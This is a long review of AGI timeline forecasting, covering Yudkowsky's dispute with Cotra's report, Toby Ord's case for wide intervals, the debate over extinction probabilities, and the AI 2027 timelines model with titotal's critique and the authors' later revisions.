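Yudkowsky returned to Cotra's report on 20 December 2025. He believed that Open Philanthropy had made its grants assuming that the median date for AGI was at least 30 years away and the risk of ruin was about 10% or less. He asked for evidence that anyone there had been able to act on shorter timelines before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person with knowledge of Open Philanthropy agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of its view in about 2020. Another wrote that most of its spending on AI safety had gone to work that would matter if AI came sooner than that, and cited Karnofsky's statement about 2036. These accounts are consistent, because a foundation can have a median of 2050 and still spend most of its money preparing for AI that arrives by 2035.

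Yudkowsky was not impressed by a 10% chance of early AI, and he compared it to an announcement on a ship that has hit an iceberg. Just as a few passengers start to listen to a man shouting about lifeboats, someone in an expensive suit stands up and says there is a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week. That is far more than enough reason for a passenger to get into a nearby lifeboat, but the speaker doesn't say so, and his calm tone suggests that there is no hurry. This is a good reason to explain what a probability means for the listener's decision, but not to raise the figure without evidence.

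A commenter then asked whether Yudkowsky's own timelines had been any better. In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though he had said the bet wasn't very serious. In December 2022 he tweeted that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter took this to mean a median of about 2028. That reading is generous, because a "fair chance" is not a median, and in the same tweet Yudkowsky guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long from there.

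He answered that "I don't know" is better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". He summed up his long reply to Cotra by saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

The commenter wasn't satisfied. Some well-known people had predicted AGI by 2027, but Yudkowsky had directed nearly all his public criticism at those who expected it around 2050, and had called them fools. That would be unfair if AGI came after 2037, so he seemed to be confident that it would come sooner. (He said he had disliked the title of *AI 2027* too, but had not complained because he expected no effect.)

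Rejecting a method doesn't commit a critic to any date. A councillor could reject the engineer's report because she had inspected the wrong footbridge, without having an opinion about the right one. But someone who calls a median of 2050 too late is saying that AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2050. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2021, when he wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky could have avoided the implication by saying that if AGI did come late, it wouldn't be for Cotra's reasons. But Yudkowsky thought it was fair for people to ask whether the estimate was too early or too late, and he answered.

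A forecast that gives only a direction can't be scored. In another discussion, a friend of Cotra's guessed that people with much shorter timelines than hers might have given a 40% chance of AGI before 2036, compared with her 15%. If AGI arrives by then, her Brier score will be 0.72 and theirs 0.36. If it doesn't, hers will be 0.02 and theirs 0.16. Nobody can score Yudkowsky's "well before 2050", because it fits both a 20% and an 80% chance of AGI by 2036.

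Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, had already complained that Yudkowsky implied, without a record anyone could check, that he was a better forecaster than others. Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Other readers tried to judge Yudkowsky by his old debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people, but found this hard to do without stated probabilities.

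For example, Yudkowsky had thought that a small group might build AI that quickly took over the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this looked less likely now that AI projects cost billions of dollars. Habryka replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that small teams would keep making important advances. Ten months later, someone counted almost 300 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but added that he had also expected large teams to contribute. If he had given a probability beforehand, others could have seen how strongly the list counted as evidence against his view.

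Yudkowsky has given probabilities for some nearer-term events. He put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16%, while Christiano put it at 8%. AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although both had thought it unlikely. One result is weak evidence about his judgement and even weaker evidence about his views on AGI, but a few dozen such results would be useful evidence.

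### "I don't know" in 2006 and 2025

In 2006 Yudkowsky was willing to offer "10 to 1000" for the apples, but in 2025 he recommended that people asked about AGI say "I don't know". These positions are consistent to the extent that the first was about belief and the second mostly about speech, a distinction he had already drawn in 2006. He has never denied having some expectation about AGI.

Yudkowsky's view of the employee who tells his boss "I don't know" is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2025. Open Philanthropy was in much the same position as that boss, because it had to make grants whether or not anyone gave it a date, and Yudkowsky thought he knew something it didn't. He could answer that he did tell it the most important part, that its timelines were too long, but a funder also needs to know by how much. A median of 2045 would hardly have affected its plans, while a median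 of 2028 might have changed most of them.

Besides saying "I don't know" or giving a wrong answer, he could have given a range of years similarly wide to his "10 to 1000" for the apples. That might have told his listeners something without false precision. It wouldn't have addressed his fear that putting numbers on his intuitions would spoil them, but he didn't mention that fear when he gave a range for the apples.

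### Planning on a wide range of dates

Ord thinks everyone should have a wide range for when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after 2026. When Wiblin (2026) interviewed him that July in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord's median hadn't changed.

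He gives two reasons for such a wide interval. The first is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume many of them are wrong. The second is that even forecasters known for short timelines often have wide ranges. Kokotajlo, for example, thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worked out what this forecast means for American presidential terms.

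| When Kokotajlo expects it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A policy-maker who heard only "four years" would probably take it to mean three to five. If she planned for the next term because it is the most likely, Kokotajlo thinks there is a 65% chance she would be wrong. Ord imagines her understanding the full forecast and saying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this slightly undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years".

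When experts disagree, an outsider has good reason to avoid a narrow range, but a wide range may still be wrong. If the experts have all read the same few reports, they may all err in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts won't remove that error.

Ord warns officials against treating uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year, and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until the experts agree, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is nearly here, when only crude measures will be left.

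Ord therefore wants governments to prepare more for early AI. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding an organisation or starting a field of research. He once thought there was no time to write another book, because it might take five years to have any effect. By his own estimate, though, the book has an 80% chance of being in time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he suggests that people specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

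The commenter who gave 50% to automated AI research within five years thought most people should concentrate on early AI. If AI comes soon, less will have changed, so it is easier to choose useful work now. The danger will also be greater, and the work will probably still help if AI comes later. Suppose that, for these reasons, preparing for early AI does three times as much good if AI comes within five years as other work does if AI comes later. With Ord's probability of 20%, preparing for early AI gets a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and other work gets 0.8, so about 43% of the effort should go to early AI. With the commenter's 50%, the share rises to 75%.

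The factor of three is invented, but the example suggests that both are partly right. Early AI should get more attention than its probability alone would justify, and how much more depends on that probability. The example is also a partial answer to Brundage, who thought dates would matter only in a choice between extremes such as one year and a hundred. Ord's 80% interval covers nearly that whole range, so a community that has to divide its efforts can't ignore dates.

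One reader asked Ord what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, because people had found the reader's answer of "between 2030 and 2040" hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. He admitted he didn't yet know the best way to put it. But he rejected the scientific habit of keeping quiet until the evidence is strong, because policy-makers need the partial evidence that exists.

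### Extinction probabilities and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to them, and that nobody can justify these estimates to a sceptic. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or ask forecasters to stop publishing, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

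To estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, a forecaster can count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is much like it. She can calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but no such theory of AI exists. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, but informed people's judgements can differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, even after they had spent months trying to persuade one another.

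A good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because exaggerating very small risks hardly changes a forecaster's ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one forecast in a hundred, and the expected difference in their average Brier scores is about 0.0000003. It would take around a trillion forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better.

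Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in 2024 that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. She argued that numbers would at least make their meaning clear. She also noted that Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and politicians contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February.

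Her example is good evidence for forecasts of events that are weeks away and easy to recognise, but little evidence for forecasts of extinction. In another example, she imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge cyberattack, which the person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original total. The example still supports her, perhaps unintentionally, because nobody could have found this mistake if she had written "very unlikely" each time.

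Only part of the argument against extinction probabilities applies to dates. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts that assume AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, which is one of the ideas behind Cotra's report. A government that wanted to ban a technology because of her median would struggle to justify the ban to people who rejected her assumptions. But the problem with tiny probabilities largely disappears. The difference between 15% and 40% for AGI before 2036 is large, and the forecasters will probably be alive to see the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable and more useful than forecasting extinction, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill on others.

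Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry about milestones is how they are defined. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined matching human intelligence as passing graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought such exams were so poor a measure of practical ability that the forecast had almost no bearing on policy.

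Ord's readers made the opposite complaint about him, that nobody could say for certain when AI had become able to take over the world. He replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, which was to estimate how long people have to make AI safe. He could have forecast when AI will be able to do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, but that date might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans, and those have little to do with how long people have to make AI safe.

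## What happened to published AI timelines

Probably the best-known AI timeline is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes how an American company might automate its own programming early in 2027 and build AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. Whether the AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do next. The five authors aimed for accuracy but called the story one of many possible futures. One of them, Eli Lifland, told Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events to the end.

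*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate forecast published with the story, estimated when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and cheaper. The definition requires that the company could run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each AI working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

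### Turning a trend into a date

The simpler version of Lifland and Jurkovic's model extends a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% *time horizon* of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecast starts in March 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

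They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months (about 250 working hours) takes about ten doublings, and going to 10 years (20,000 hours) takes about 16.

METR had found that the 80% horizon doubled about every 7.5 months between 2019 and 2025, but the 50% horizon had grown faster since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. They also thought each doubling might be easier than the one before, and both gave 40% or more to a version in which each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

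*T*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*) months.

With *T* = 4.5, *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, that is about 29 months, compared with 45 if the doubling time stays the same. The table shows when the horizon would reach each threshold.

| How the horizon grows | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7.5 months | Mid-2031 | Mid-2035 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 |
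| Starts at 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |

These dates come from the trend alone. The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they release. It also assumes progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The forecast is the median date from many runs of the model, each with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Lifland and Jurkovic both got 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 and 2025 to 2033 respectively.

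After allowing for things outside their models, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028 and Lifland gave 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives some of FutureSearch's reasons. Even on a well-defined project, a team of AIs has to work out which approach to try first, who does what and how to combine the results. People who forecast within a model may also overlook whatever the model leaves out.

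### Why the story is set in 2027

Work on the first draft of AI 2027 began in January 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, partly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take too long and change little of importance. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

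They still thought 2027 was about the most likely single year, or the *mode*. In a footnote on the front page, reprinted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they wrote that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years or never. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives an 82% chance to AGI not arriving in 2027.

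Many readers missed the footnote. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword saying they didn't know when AGI would arrive. After another round of news stories, they published a longer correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), under the name of AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work. In it, they complain that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers had also compared the old mode with a new median and presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

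Comparing an old mode with a new median exaggerates how far a forecast has moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. A reader who took 2027, Kokotajlo's old mode, as his earlier forecast would think the delay was about a year longer. AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for this confusion because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

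The title made the misreading easy. When Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title but saw no point in complaining, Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked Yudkowsky's advice early in the project and would probably have changed it if he had objected. Kokotajlo's first two choices in the team's vote had also contained the year, and he later thought only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Another reader thought no other title would have attracted as much attention.

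One of Ord's readers found it slightly disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. Lifland answered that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles would be fine as long as the authors were open about it. They did disclose the choice, but in a footnote, which far fewer people see than the title.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. He objected most to the version in which each doubling takes 10% less time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only

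4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. If Claude's horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, it would have needed about 36 more doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold. That would have delayed reaching the threshold by only about 15 months, because the later doublings take almost no time.

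Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that doublings get easier or that 10% is the right figure.

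They offered two reasons for expecting acceleration. The first is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by METR's definition. If such an AI can be built with finite computation and better methods, growth must at some point be faster than a steady doubling, though not necessarily by 2027. They also think long tasks depend more on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year project is already close to being able to do a two-year one. This could make growth speed up earlier, but the argument rests mainly on Lifland's experience of coding projects. He thought the effect would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months.

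titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's results about equally well, so the past data can't show which is right. One curve reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months by then. The authors agreed that many curves fit the same points, but still decided that they should have given acceleration more weight.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI research had gone at about 0.6 times its speed without any AI assistance, which made no sense. The cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland had estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, he had meant to take the geometric mean of the two gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and add 1:

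1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The code took the geometric mean of the full factors instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Research at the model's halfway point to a superhuman coder was therefore going three times as fast as it would without AI, but Lifland had intended it to be less than twice as fast. Fixing this made the median forecast about nine months later.

Another objection concerned the more complex version of the model, which the authors preferred. It starts with the date when AI reaches a high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores and got a date in 2026, but in the simulation they used their own ranges instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also assumed that scores would level off well above the best human's. Readers who saw the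 graph could easily have thought that the data determined more of the forecast than they did.

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The corrections to the simpler version, along with a few of the authors' own improvements, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

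### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's strongest complaint was about how people used the model. He didn't mind rough models as an exercise, but he had seen people base life decisions on this one. In his field, scientists want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good match with past data before anyone relies on it. He advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

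Lifland replied with the example of deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot at first and pays off over a career, so it is worth less if AGI is near. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids every long commitment because the future is uncertain is in effect assuming that it may be close. Lifland thought the alternative to modelling was "vibes", and that vibes plus a model were better than vibes alone.

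He also pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean different things. If AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 1%. Someone who gives even a little weight to what researchers at AI companies expect would put that chance much higher. So anyone who wants a robust plan still has to decide which dates it should be robust to.

Lifland is right that the student can't avoid making some assumption. But whether this model helps her depends on how likely a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would have to be for her to change her plans. If her threshold were 10%, correcting the model's mistakes would not affect her choice. If it were 40%, she would change her plans based on the original model but not the corrected one. Anyone using a rough model for a decision like this could check whether other plausible inputs would reverse it.

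Lifland's forecasts are some evidence for trusting judgement over the model. In April 2025 he put his overall median for a superhuman coder at 2030 because he suspected that the model had faults he hadn't found. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's 2028. This supports his case for combining the two, although here the correction came from his judgement.

### Later, then earlier

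Kokotajlo and Lifland have continued to publish their medians. They now define AGI as AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly all mental work. In their newer forecasts, they have replaced the superhuman coder with an *automated coder*, an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. They expect the automated coder to come before AGI, so a reader who confuses the two could mistakenly think a forecast had changed by several years.

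| When they forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | No forecast | No forecast |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No forecast | No forecast |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

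Lifland moved his date to 2033 partly because of the corrections to the model, then to 2035 in November 2025 after seeing early results from its replacement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That last change was a judgement about what the trend means rather than something the measurements required.

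Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again on 16 August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

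Nobody knows the present speed-up very well. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 times. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 for a speed-up of 1.2 and the autumn of 2027 for a speed-up of 4. Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for each of them, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought, which is a milder form of anchoring.

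The August update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and the team found that its members had been making different assumptions. The new condition makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score, because if governments restrict AI and AGI arrives late, nobody will know for sure whether the forecasts were wrong.

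Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI Futures has since moved its dates earlier again. He disagrees with its new forecast for an AI that can fully automate AI research, and puts the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people who shortened their timelines after a recent METR report should have done so months before, because the report only confirmed what AI companies had been saying. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI could become able to improve itself fully in 2027. He had previously expected 2028. One of his reasons for the change was a new test of how well AI runs experiments, in which the best model beat a group of human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost.

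New evidence should change a forecast, but a forecaster who makes full use of her evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and his next five recorded revisions all moved it earlier, ending at 2031. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022 without ever rising. Both may have reacted too slowly to progress in those years, or real news may have surprised them several times. Five moves in one direction are too few to tell which. Since April 2025, their medians have moved in both directions.

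The size of the changes is more informative, because a median that moves four years later in nine months, and then a year and a half earlier in three months, has low resilience. The published 80% intervals were wide enough to imply this already. Lifland's interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050, so all his later medians were well inside it. Someone who had planned around that interval would have had little reason to change plans with each update.

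### How the authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* is specific enough for its authors to compare it with events. In April 2026 they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and in August they put it at 70–90%. If progress continued at 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which would mean early 2028.

By the authors' account, the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", predicted events well. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. In it, China's government combines the country's AI projects and gives them enormous computing power, and the authors think they would have heard if that had happened. They had also expected the leading American company to be secure against major criminal hackers by then, and they don't think Anthropic or OpenAI is. Their prediction that the best Chinese models would be six months behind was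 about right, since the gap is about seven months according to one analysis. Their largest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in a survey of public concerns.

The authors graded their own forecasts, and they say the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. They dropped some older predictions from the August comparison, including those about test scores in mid-2025. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet, so others can check them. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had chosen the measures in April 2025.

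*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, instead argues that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than the scenario's curve or METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because METR's tasks need a clear pass or fail and real work is messier. If so, a forecast can be nearly right about test results and still be years too early about when AI can do the real work. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, which hadn't published as much detail.

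### Surveys, panels and tournaments

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Either many researchers hadn't thought the question through, or they took "occupation" to mean something different. Quoting 2047 as what AI researchers expect is therefore misleading without the wording of the question.

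Such a figure can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the same survey's answer to the question about tasks moved from 2060 to 2047.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction risks, the experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky's 16% was a better forecast than either. Experts on the institute's more recent panel have also underestimated some gains on AI tests. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and he moved his AGI median from 2060 to 2050.

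These errors were all in the same direction, but they don't show that the same people's AGI dates are too late. Tests are easier to score than jobs, and AI companies work hard to do well on them. If Naam is right, people may underestimate future test scores while overestimating what those scores will mean for real work.

On Metaculus, the median dates for AGI moved both later and earlier in 2025 and 2026. One person changing their mind can't move the median far. But Metaculus questions specify particular tests that an AI must pass, so a change in the median can reflect news about one of those tests more than news about AGI. Forecasters may also interpret a question differently from how it is written. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040 on a question about machines matching human intelligence, but he was thinking of something more demanding than the question's written definition.

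We can't tell from these records whether anyone is well calibrated on the arrival of AGI, because each forecaster will get only one outcome and it hasn't happened yet. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasts in general and found little of it. In Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy on world politics fell towards chance at about five years. In a later study, experts looking 25 years ahead had a good Brier score of 0.07, but they were forecasting slow-moving political trends, which are easy to predict because they seldom change.

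Sempere adds that people with good records on short-range forecasts may have learned to expect little change. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always says 0% will usually have a better record than someone who says 2%, until it happens. Groups with strong records on other questions also disagree about AI. Sempere's own forecasting group expected more from it than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

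### Did anyone act on the dates?

In 2023 Sempere thought that forecasts about AI were rarely tied to particular decisions. Metaculus, for instance, had asked how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030. He suggested asking questions whose answers somebody could use, such as whether a given line of safety research would succeed or whether a funder would renew its grants.

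*AI 2027* reached many more people than a forecasting tournament does, with nearly a million visits to its website in the first few weeks. titotal said he had seen people base life decisions on it. A reader who defended the model looked for examples and found people who had moved into AI safety work, changed how much they saved, or put off having children, starting a doctorate or buying a house. He thought these were sensible and mostly reversible precautions, but putting off having children is harder to reverse than saving more for a few years.

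It is hard to know how much the forecast influenced these choices. The same reader knew people in AI policy who had made career decisions partly because of short timelines, but he knew of none who had done so because of *AI 2027* alone. These people had also watched AI improve and heard company leaders predict AGI within five years. Nobody has compared them with similar people who never read the forecast.

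Kokotajlo himself drew the clearest link between a date and a decision. In February 2024, he wrote that he expected to need his money within the next three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time. By January 2026, his median had moved to December 2030, though it has since moved earlier.
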